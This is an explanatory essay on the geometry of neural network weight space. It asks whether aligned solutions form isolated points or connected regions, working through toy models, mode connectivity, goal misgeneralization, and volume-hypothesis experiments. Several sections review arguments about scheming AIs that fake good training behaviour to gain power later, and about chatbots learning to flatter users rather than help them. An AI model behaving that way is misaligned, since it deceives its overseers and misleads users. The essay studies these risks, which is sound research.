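# Are Aligned Solutions in Neural Network Weight Space Isolated Points or Connected Regions?

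## What isolated, connected and aligned mean for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, ranging from a few thousand in small research networks to billions in large language models. Each point in weight space is one complete setting of these weights, so a trained network is a single point. Training moves this point by gradient descent. At each step, a program computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on some of the training data, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times.

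A successful run ends at a minimiser, a weight setting whose training loss is close to the lowest attainable. Which minimiser it reaches depends partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained fifty copies of one image classifier, changing only the seed. The copies ended at fifty different points in weight space, yet they labelled 75.9 per cent of held-out photographs correctly, give or take 0.11 points. Such similar accuracy does not guarantee that they behave alike on other kinds of input.

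This matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as their designers intend. Two examples small enough to work by hand show why two inferences are unsafe as they stand. The first is that if the weight settings that produce good behavior are scattered among others that score equally well but produce bad behavior, a good result might be luck, and a small later change to the weights might undo it. The second is that if the good settings form one wide region, developers have more room for error.

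### Why aligned solutions are only some of the minimisers

A deployed system receives many inputs that differ in kind from its training data, called out-of-distribution inputs. An aligned solution is a minimiser that also behaves as intended on these inputs. A low loss can't show that a solution is aligned, because the loss doesn't measure behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs.

D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for the general condition in which several solutions are equally good according to the training data and the loss but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases in which undesirable behaviour improves a network's score. In one medical data set, for instance, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, and a classifier that used the marks scored better than one that ignored them. When a task is only underspecified, a well-behaved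 network scores as well as any other, but the loss does not favour it.

The same thing can happen with goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Training had more boxes than keys, so collecting every key always made sense. When keys outnumbered boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses this case to distinguish incompetence on new inputs from competent pursuit of an unintended goal.

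Training scores will not show whether a network pursues the intended goal or a proxy for it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) sorts the levels of its games into non-distinguishing ones, where the two goals call for the same actions, and distinguishing ones, where they call for different actions. In two of the games, every training method scored high on the non-distinguishing levels, but some methods produced agents that pursued the proxy on the distinguishing levels.

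No experiment can check a network on every possible input, so each one measures a proxy for alignment, such as accuracy on altered images or how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A proxy can make a network look more aligned than it is. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) warns that a network may get a high out-of-distribution score by accident and could still fail unexpectedly. It also argues that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, so the problem is a matter of degree.

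### Isolated points, connected regions and barriers

A minimiser is isolated if every small enough move away from it raises the loss. A set of minimisers is connected if a continuous path runs between any two of them without leaving the set. (Mathematicians call this path-connectedness and have a slightly weaker notion of connectedness as well. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, consider sets on which the two differ unlikely to turn up in deep learning.)

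*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) traces how researchers went from picturing the minima of a deep network as separate to picturing them as connected low-loss regions. Counting weights and training examples explains part of the change. If the output is a single number, each example imposes at most one condition on the weights. A network with n weights and d examples, where n is larger than d, therefore has at least n − d directions in which its weights can move without changing the loss. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) restates this count. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) proved a precise version for smooth networks, in which the zero-loss settings, if there are any, form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions after at most an arbitrarily small change to the data. Such a surface has no isolated points, but it may consist of several separate pieces, and the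 theorem does not determine how many. The count also does not apply to every network in use, because developers usually train large language models on far more words than the models have weights.

To find out whether two trained networks lie in one region, researchers usually begin with the straight line between them. They mix the two weight settings θ₁ and θ₂ in the proportions 1 − λ and λ, and measure the loss L of each mixture. The loss barrier is the largest excess of that loss over the weighted average of the losses at the ends:

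barrier(θ₁, θ₂) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of { L((1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂) − [(1 − λ)L(θ₁) + λL(θ₂)] }

*Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) credits this form to Entezari and colleagues. The weighting matters when the two ends have different losses. If the losses at the ends are 0 and 0.4 and the loss rises linearly between them, the barrier is 0. *BUMP* (2026) and Crisostomi subtract the plain average instead, which would give a barrier of 0.2 in this example. But both restrict the definition to networks of about equal loss, where the two versions agree.

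Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier on the straight line between them is near zero. In practice, that means below a threshold, which researchers typically set at the noise in the loss measurement, according to *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024). Barriers usually peak at the halfway point. Mode connectivity is a weaker property that requires only some low-loss path, usually a curved one that avoids the barrier on the straight line. Here, a basin is a region where the straight line between any two points has low loss. *Don't Stop Me Yet* instead uses the word for the basin of attraction of a minimum.

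The straight line between two networks in weight space can cross a barrier even when both networks behave identically. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights into and out of each, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and the total for a network with several hidden layers is the product of the layers' counts. Two training runs can therefore learn the same function but end far apart only because their neurons are in a different order. To account for this, researchers often reorder one network's neurons to match the other's before measuring the barrier between them. *BUMP* calls such a pair "aligned", a use of the word unrelated to behaving as intended.

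### Two branches, and how a spare neuron joins them

Suppose a network with a single hidden neuron multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so it predicts a·b·x, and the target is x itself. If x² averages 1 over the data, the loss is (ab − 1)². *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this loss surface as a toy example. The minimisers satisfy ab = 1 and form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

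No point on the curve is isolated. A network's weights can move from (2, ½) to (½, 2) along their branch while the loss stays at 0. The straight line between them passes through (1.25, 1.25), where ab is about 1.56 and the loss is about 0.32. The two points are therefore mode connected, but not linearly mode connected.

Curved paths also fail to connect the two branches without raising the loss. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, yet their midpoint (0, 0) has loss 1, which makes the barrier 1. A detour cannot lower the barrier, because a must pass through 0 on its way from positive to negative, and wherever a is 0 the network outputs 0 and its loss is 1. If we loosen the definition of a minimiser to allow some loss, the branches stay disconnected until it allows a loss of 1. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue the symmetries involved in *Symmetry in Neural Network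 Parameter Spaces*. Multiplying a by a positive number and dividing b by the same number moves the network along its branch, while flipping both signs moves it to the other branch.

Now add a second hidden neuron. The prediction becomes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)·x and the condition for zero loss becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. In the order (a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂), the two old solutions are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0), with the new neuron idle. Five straight legs lead from one to the other:

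| Point | Change on the way to the next point | Why a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ stays at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | a₂ rises to 1 | b₂ is 0, so the second neuron adds nothing |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | b₁ falls to 0 as b₂ rises to 1 | a₁ and a₂ are both 1, so the sum is b₁ + b₂ |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | a₁ falls to −1 | b₁ is 0, so the first neuron adds nothing |
| (−1, 0, 1, 1) | b₁ falls to −1 as b₂ falls to 0 | the sum is −b₁ + b₂ |
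| (−1, −1, 1, 0) | a₂ falls to 0 | b₂ is 0 again |
| (−1, −1, 0, 0) | end of the path | |

The loss is 0 throughout. The first neuron can change sign while the second produces the whole output, so the two branches are now parts of one connected set.

The straight line between the two ends still passes through the point where all four weights are 0, so its barrier is 1. Swapping the second network's neurons turns it into (0, 0, −1, −1), and the barrier between it and (1, 1, 0, 0) drops to 0.25. Flipping the signs of its first neuron's weights instead makes it identical to the first network, so there is no barrier. A measured barrier therefore depends on which symmetries the experimenter has allowed for.

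Theorems show that spare neurons have the same effect in less trivial networks. In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) start from a network with exactly as many neurons as its task needs and only one zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings. Each reordering is an isolated point. Adding one neuron per layer connects them all into a single set, by a path much like the one in the table. The result applies to smooth activation functions, but not to linear units or ReLU, a common activation that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. For ReLU, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) gives a case in which a network of n neurons has exactly n! isolated minima when it learns to imitate a target of the same size, and a larger network learning the same target has a continuum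 of minima.

Width alone does not connect the solutions. Zhao and colleagues studied linear networks of l layers in which the inputs, outputs and hidden layers all have the same width. At every width, the zero-loss set has 2^(l−1) separate pieces, so a two-layer network has two, as in the a·b·x example. In the table, a neuron beyond those the task requires joins the pieces. Large networks usually have many such extra neurons, and curved low-loss paths connect many large networks that were trained separately. Straight low-loss paths can also connect them once enough symmetries are accounted for, as Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, found for language models of 160 million weights.

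### A connected target that training misses

In the a·b·x example, every minimiser behaves identically on every input, so the minimisers cannot differ in alignment. They can differ when a network has two inputs and predicts u·x₁ + v·x₂, with x₁ and x₂ equal in every training example and their common value as the target. If x₁² again averages 1, the loss is (u + v − 1)² and the minimisers form the line u + v = 1.

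Suppose the designers want the network to rely on x₁. For example, x₁ might encode an object's shape and x₂ its colour, in a data set where the two always agree. We call a solution aligned if v lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The training examples can't show whether a solution is aligned, because shape and colour agree in all of them. On an unfamiliar input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the network outputs 1 − 2v, which is the intended 1 if v is 0, but 0 if v is 0.5 and −1 if v is 1. A badly chosen test, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.9, would miss the problem, because a network that relies equally on both inputs outputs 0.95, which is close to the intended 1. A network's "mechanism" can mean either the input features it relies on or the internal computation by which it reaches its answer.

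The aligned set is the segment from (1.1, −0.1) to (0.9, 0.1). Every straight line between two of its points has a barrier of exactly 0, and no set could be better connected. Gradient descent from small random weights almost never ends there. Because x₁ equals x₂, each step changes u and v by the same amount, so the difference u − v keeps its starting value u₀ − v₀. At the end u + v = 1 holds as well, and the two equations together give

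v = (1 + v₀ − u₀)/2

When u₀ and v₀ are both near 0, v ends near 0.5. If both are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, about one run in 130 million ends in the aligned segment. Different seeds give nearly the same wrong answer.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show the general rule behind this formula. On a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent that reaches zero loss ends at the minimiser closest to its starting point, whatever the step size and however the data is divided into batches. The seed therefore affects the endpoint only through the starting weights, not through the order of the data. For other training methods, they give cases in which the step size alone changes the endpoint. This is a simple form of path dependence, in which a model's behaviour depends on how its training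 went. Networks with ReLU units depart from the linear rule even under plain gradient descent. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds that these networks have a data-dependent selection step that linear models lack. The formula for v therefore describes only one small model, though the trap it illustrates also applies to others.

D'Amour and colleagues built a more realistic version from a standard epidemic model. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the length D of the infectious period, but early case counts determine only the growth rate β − 1/D. Many pairs of values fit those counts equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that gradient descent found depended on the initial value of D, and changing the distribution of initial values changed the distribution of forecasts.

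### Four separate questions

The two toy models show that whether solutions are connected does not by itself determine whether training finds them. The good solutions of the a·b·x network form two disconnected pieces, yet gradient descent with small steps reaches one of them from every start except those on the line a = −b. In the network with weights u and v, the aligned solutions form a single connected piece, but training misses them. Whether the aligned set is connected is therefore a separate question from how large it is, how often training reaches it, and how easily a model leaves it.

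Whether two solutions are connected depends on which set of solutions is considered. The point (1, 0) is aligned and (0.5, 0.5) is not, yet the training loss is 0 along the whole line between them. A zero barrier on training data means that two networks are in the same connected region of minimisers, but it does not show that they behave alike.

The size of a set of solutions is defined only relative to a chosen measure. The line u + v = 1 is infinitely long, so the fraction of it that is aligned depends on the range considered. A tenth of the points with v between 0 and 1 are aligned, compared with a fiftieth of those with v between −5 and 5. For real networks, researchers can choose a probability measure on weight space and estimate a local volume, which is the share of weight space under that measure occupied by the networks around a given one that behave almost as it does.

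How often training reaches the aligned segment depends on the training procedure as well as on the set of minimisers. Raising the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.1 to 1 increases the share of runs that end in the segment from one in 130 million to about 9 per cent. The minimisers are the same in both cases, so the size of the segment alone does not determine either share.

How easily a model's weights leave an aligned region matters most when someone trains the model further. Developers make a chatbot by pretraining a base model from its starting weights, then turning it into an assistant through post-training, which includes safety training. Users may then adapt the assistant to their own purposes. The safety basin is the region around the safety-trained weights where the model still refuses harmful requests.

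In the toy model, training can easily move the weights off the aligned segment. Suppose the weights start at (1, 0) and the model trains on a new example with x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and target 1, at a step size of 0.05. The first step takes v to 0.1, the edge of the segment, and the second takes it to 0.19. If a disturbance instead moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.3), retraining on the original data takes them to (0.85, 0.15), which removes all of the excess loss but only half of the error in v.

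## The view that aligned solutions are a small target

Training almost never takes the two-weight network above to its aligned segment. Some writers on AI risk expect the training of powerful AI systems to miss aligned solutions in much the same way. They think that only a few of the solutions that score well in training are aligned, and that training has no particular tendency to find those few. They argue mostly about goals and values and seldom about weights, and much of the dispute is about the step from their arguments to a claim about the size of a region in weight space.

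### Why a near miss may not be enough

The size of a target depends partly on how much error it tolerates. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human values tolerate very little. He expects the future to contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". His best-known example is boredom. A powerful mind that had nearly all human values but lacked the dislike of repetition might find one highly optimised experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of discovery without caring whether it had discovered anything.

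Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be fatal, but he doesn't claim this of every value. If we picture sets of values as points in a space, the acceptable region is very thin in some directions and may be wide in others. He also considers the reply that any capable mind would get bored, and answers it with a counting argument over possible minds. Efficient search needs only a limited amount of exploration, he argues, so the vast majority of possible goal-driven minds would settle on the best option they had found and repeat it.

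In the boredom example, a specification of human values leaves out one item. A network trained on human writing doesn't learn values from such a list, and that writing often describes boredom. Fragility therefore concerns how much harm a given error in values would do, and doesn't show how often training produces such an error.

### What training leaves open

In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares ask why an AI would pursue any aim except the one its developers trained into it. They answer, "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer smooth, regular arm movements, approving looks from its owner or bright colours, and most likely it would have a mixture of many such preferences. Each of these preferences leads to a red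 barn in training, but they lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Their main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but most people have no drive to have as many children as possible, and when sperm and egg banks made hundreds of offspring possible, few rushed to donate. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's chatbots behave well for most users in most situations. They describe this behaviour as an equilibrium among many internal drives, which also depends on the AI's intelligence and inputs. A much more capable AI that controlled more of its surroundings could settle into a different equilibrium.

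In chapter 4 of the book, they write that training a powerful AI might produce preferences so chaotic that "if you tried it twice, you'd get different results each time". Their argument doesn't need this claim, only that the preferences differ from the intended ones. In its summary of the book, AI Frontiers compares such preferences to the peacock's tail, which would have been hard to foresee. But an outcome can be hard to foresee even if every training run produces it.

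### The counting argument

Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a more explicit argument about one kind of misaligned model. A schemer, in his sense, is a model that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later, for the sake of some goal that reaches beyond the training task. Slightly condensed, the argument runs:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. If the developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it has to value gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
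2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as maximising paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because scoring well now serves all of them.
3. In this sense, more of the possible high-scoring models are schemers than not.
4. Other things equal, we should therefore expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith presents the counting argument as an extension of a more basic worry, that aligned goals are a narrow class and so a hard target to hit. The basic version ignores the power of selection. People can build working cars even though almost no arrangement of car parts is one. The counting argument accounts for selection by considering only models that already score well. Aligned models are an even smaller group than Carlsmith's non-schemers, because a model can be misaligned without scheming. According to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), the general pattern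 is that if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

Premise 2 holds only if scheming is a good strategy, and Carlsmith has doubts about this. Training keeps changing a schemer's weights while it schemes. Since any schemer-like goal would produce the same good behaviour, the training score would not stop the goal from drifting. A model that expected its goal to drift would have less reason to scheme for it.

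He also distrusts the step from 3 to 4, which treats training as if it were equally likely to pick any high-scoring model. Suppose a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If we don't know which cuisine Bob likes, we can't infer much about where he ate from the number of restaurants. Even enormous ratios may not matter much. If schemer-like goals outnumbered the others by 2^100 to 1, and each step of gradient descent could halve the candidates, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith therefore relies most on a version he calls the hazy counting argument and describes as "unprincipled and informal": there seem to be many ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

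### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. A network overfits when it memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas an overfitting network can give almost any answer to an example it hasn't seen. So there are more overfitting networks, and by the same logic we should expect training to produce one.

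They illustrate this with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained only 992 problems. The number of functions that fit all 992 has more than 430 million digits. A function picked at random from these would get about one in 19,999 of the remaining problems right, but the trained network generalised to new problems.

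Large networks can represent the bad functions, but ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded failure on held-out data. The resulting networks classified the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 per cent on test data, where guessing gives 50. They usually lay close in weight space to the good solution that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5 per cent.

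Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the outcomes. The principle works for the six faces of a die, but when applied to every angle at which a die could come to rest, it predicts that dice will often balance on their corners. They also reject the reply that we may count goals but not functions because goals are more fundamental than behaviour. In their view, a goal is only a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, and a network has no separate component that stores one. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

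The parody works well against a uniform count of functions, which predicts something plainly false, but less well against the wider worry about alignment. A network that solves new addition problems has learned addition and hasn't just memorised sums. But the key-collecting agent described earlier had also learned something general, and it competently applied the wrong rule once keys outnumbered boxes. Belrose and Pope answer that a system only has to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. This is a sound answer if those situations resemble the training data, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about situations that don't.

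### Counting goals, functions and weight settings

Evan Hubinger, whose earlier work on scheming Carlsmith discusses at length, replied that the essay counts the wrong things. He grants that some people make the simple argument it attacks, but says that he does not. In his example, a learner sees a few points on a straight line. Counting programs favours learning the line, even though counting functions favours memorising the points and doing something arbitrary elsewhere. Many programs compute the line, since anyone can take the shortest one and add comments or other bits that do nothing. A program that memorises the points uses more of its length to store them, which leaves less room for such additions.

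The same applies to weights, because many weight settings compute the same function, as permutation symmetry shows. The difference is easy to calculate for an invented machine that has 20 bits of memory and answers yes or no to 19 questions. If the first bit is 0, the next three bits select one of eight simple rules, which determines all the answers, and the other 16 bits have no effect. If the first bit is 1, the other 19 bits list the answers, one per question. The training data contain the answers to ten of the questions, and of the eight rules, only the intended one gets all ten right.

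That leaves nine questions open, so 2^9, or 512, functions fit the training data. The intended rule leaves 16 bits free, so it accounts for 2^16, or 65,536, memory settings. The lists account for 512 settings, one of which gives the intended answers. The last row of the table adds a second rule that also gets all ten training answers right but differs from the intended rule on some of the other nine.

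| What we count | Number that fit the training data | Share with the intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | 512 | 0.2% |
| Memory settings, one rule fits | 66,048 | 99.2% |
| Memory settings, two rules fit | 131,584 | 49.8% |

Lists are rare when we count settings, so this count doesn't falsely predict overfitting. The alignment problem remains, because in the last row nearly every setting generalises by a simple rule, but only about half follow the intended one. If the unintended rule took one bit fewer to specify, it would have twice as many settings as the intended rule.

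Models can also be counted by their goals. Suppose a goal takes 16 bits to specify, and a model with any goal except the intended one passes training by scheming. Schemers' goals then outnumber the intended goal by 65,535 to 1. But a schemer also needs machinery to work out that behaving well now will serve its goal later. If that machinery takes up 10 bits that a model with the intended goal leaves free, the ratio in memory settings falls to about 64 to 1. If it takes up 20 bits, models with the intended goal outnumber schemers by about 16 to 1.

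Neither quantity is known for a real network, and the participants disagree about both. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes calls counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to vary. He thinks the schemer's machinery adds almost nothing to its specification, since a powerful AI must be able to plan and deceive whatever its goal. Carlsmith instead suggests that the intended goal may add little. By his rough estimate, a concept like honesty takes up at most a millionth of a large model's capacity. Any capable model will also need to understand what its developers want, so making that its goal may require little more than a pointer to knowledge it already has.

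Hubinger says he would be happy to count over the weights of real networks but doesn't think anyone understands them well enough to do it. One of the essay's two authors agrees that weights are the right place to look, provided each setting counts in proportion to its probability at initialisation, but would no longer call the result a counting argument because it doesn't rely on indifference. The two sides therefore disagree partly about terminology. Both reject the uniform count of functions, and the remaining question is about measured volumes, which the opposing view also relies on. Another commenter maintains that unintended generalisations still vastly outweigh intended ones on any reasonable weighting, but gives no calculation.

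Even a perfect count of weight settings would not settle how often training reaches the aligned ones, as the two-weight network showed.

### What a small target implies about reruns

If training were equally likely to pick any of 65,536 goals that pass, two separate runs would end with the same goal about once in 65,536 pairs. That prediction depends on the goals being equally likely, not on the target being small. In the two-weight network the target is tiny, yet runs with different seeds still reach nearly the same wrong answer.

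Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a way of missing the target that repeated training runs could share. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, they compare AIs to squirrels, which hoard nuts out of instinct rather than a plan to survive the winter. They write that gradient descent tends to build whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour immediately. The training data for chatbots fit two targets equally well, helping the user and getting the user to say that the chatbot was helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that current chatbots are learning the second. If the mechanism for that is the easiest to build in one run, it is probably the easiest to build in other runs too.

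This seems to conflict with the passage about getting different results each time, but both could be true. Two runs might share a tendency to flatter users and differ in finer preferences that matter only once a system is far more capable. Carlsmith also expects successive AIs to have similar values. He thinks GPT-6's values would likely be much closer to GPT-8's than to a given set of human values (both models were hypothetical when he wrote). He doesn't find this reassuring, because a schemer that expects its successors to share its values has less need to protect its own and can work directly towards giving AIs power.

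Those who hold the view must therefore expect most training runs to miss the target, but they need not expect the misses to be spread out in any particular way. If models trained from two seeds act differently where only one action is acceptable, at least one of them has missed. If they act alike, they may both be right or both be wrong, and the only way to tell is to test them on inputs where a right model and a wrong one would act differently, like the game levels described earlier. Researchers can build such inputs for today's models, but Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is about superintelligent systems in conditions that no current test reproduces. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that they offer no theory that data could refute.

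The pattern of misses also affects how hard they are to correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to run right, whether or not the coin was there. Placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted the new data. One change to the data may correct every run that shares a miss, if developers notice the error, but if each run misses in its own way, they would have to look for the error again after every run.

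## The view that training favours a large region of good solutions

Hubinger and one of the critics he was answering agree that it is better to count weight settings than functions, as long as each setting counts in proportion to its probability at initialisation. The volume hypothesis makes two claims about this count in real networks. The first is that, among the weight settings with low training loss, those that compute simple, well-generalising functions fill far more of weight space than those that overfit. The second is that training ends in each low-loss region roughly in proportion to the region's volume. If both are true, networks generalise mainly because of their architecture, and almost any method of lowering the loss would produce networks that generalise.

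In a space with many dimensions, a small difference in width makes an enormous difference in volume. Making a square 1 per cent wider adds about 2 per cent to its area, and making a cube 1 per cent wider adds about 3 per cent to its volume. In a million dimensions, a region 1 per cent wider than another of the same shape has 1.01^1,000,000 times the volume, or about 10^4321. Even a difference in width of a thousandth of one per cent gives a factor of about 22,000. So if the chance that training ends in a region is proportional to the region's volume, nearly every run should end in the widest kind of solution, whether or not anyone wants the behaviour it produces.

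### Drawing networks at random

One way to test the hypothesis is to find solutions without gradient descent. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, with a method they call guess and check. A program draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the resulting network labels all the training images correctly, and draws again if it doesn't. They used a small image classifier with over 10,000 weights and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The network was large enough to label all of these correctly while getting all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which uses a few examples at each step.

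In that comparison, Chiang and colleagues included only networks with similar losses after rescaling the weights, as the slides for the talk *Loss landscape is all you need* explain. Without that restriction, SGD did much better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the match between SGD and guessing to the starting weights. Starting weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny once a network gets the labels right, and training almost stops. On a task with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD with these starting weights had an average test accuracy of 83.6 per cent, against 82.8 per cent for guessing. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guessing didn't change, because rescaling a layer of this network doesn't change its answers. Peleg and Hein also used guessed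 networks as starting points for SGD, and their test accuracy rose in almost all cases. They conclude that the best functions fill only a small part of the volume of weight space that fits so few images.

Sixteen images constrain a network very little, but guessing becomes too slow with many more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated what guessing would find on larger training sets. It used the Wang–Landau method, a random walk through weight space that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The walk gives an estimate of how many networks have each combination. Every weight was either 1 or −1, so measuring volume meant counting networks. The table gives test accuracy for the smallest of the paper's three networks, which had ten classes. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among the networks that fit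 the training data.

| Images of | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

The gap usually shrank as the data grew, but for a deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points when the number of digit images rose from 300 to 600. Pakman and colleagues also describe experiments by Yang and colleagues, who used more data and a different sampling method. In many of these experiments, the typical network that fit the data generalised at least as well as a trained one. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had already found the same tendency in a small network that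 learned to separate points on spirals.

Random sampling and training could reach similar accuracy by finding different functions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the functions directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network a million times, from different starting weights, to tell odd digits from even ones in 10,000 images, and recorded how each copy labelled 100 test images. They also estimated how often a random draw of weights that fit the training data would produce each labelling, using an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks. Of the about 10^30 possible labellings, the same few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The average error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. This is good evidence that training on that task favoured functions that occupy more volume in weight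 space. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, and two networks that agreed on all 100 counted as the same function even if they differed on other inputs.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random sampling generalises under certain conditions. Suppose a small network with w neurons per layer and d layers would explain the data, but the network in use has W neurons per layer and D layers. Draw its weights uniformly, within fixed limits, from all the settings that fit n training examples. Then, with high probability, the chance of an error on a new input is at most about

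w·d·W·D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. If w is 10, d is 2, W is 1,000 and D is 10, the numerator is 200,000, although the large network has about ten million weights. The reason is much the same as for the machine with 20 bits of memory. The small network fits inside the large one in a vast number of ways, and most of the remaining weights can vary without changing what the network does. As in the experiments, the new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

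Networks that generalise equally well can differ in robustness. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, on a modular arithmetic task. After memorising new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95 per cent on the original task, while the AdamW-trained networks fell to about 75 per cent. On this task, training found good solutions that were less robust than typical ones.

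### The volume around one trained network

A random draw of weights would essentially never produce a working network of realistic size. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They estimate its local volume by measuring how far its weights can move before its behaviour changes noticeably. (Nora Belrose also co-wrote the reply to the counting argument.)

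To measure how differently two networks behave, they use the KL divergence, a number that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If the anchor has weights θ and gives the probabilities f(x; θ) for an input x, the cost of moving to other weights θ′ is

C(θ′) = average over inputs x of KL( f(x; θ) ‖ f(x; θ′) )

The usual cutoff is a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. If the anchor gives each of two answers a probability of 50 per cent, a network that gives them 57 and 43 per cent is almost exactly at the cutoff. The formula doesn't use the correct answers, so it compares behaviour, not accuracy. The neighbourhood contains every θ′ that can be reached from the anchor in a straight line along which the KL divergence stays below the cutoff. A straight line between two other points in the neighbourhood may leave it.

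The next step is to measure how far the neighbourhood extends. For a direction u, a program searches for the distance r(u) at which the cost reaches the cutoff. With n weights, the volume is

volume = (A/n) × average over all directions u of r(u)^n

where A is the surface area of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. In two dimensions A is the circumference 2π, so the formula gives π times the average of r², which for a circle is the familiar πr².

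Estimating this average from a sample of random directions almost always gives a result that is far too small, by millions of orders of magnitude for large networks, because raising r to the power n lets a few very long directions dominate the average. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in a million dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 100 along the other half. A random direction runs partly along every axis, so the short axes limit nearly every measured radius to about 1.41. A sphere with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 10, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 7.07^1,000,000, or 10^849,500. Sampling a few thousand more directions makes almost no difference.

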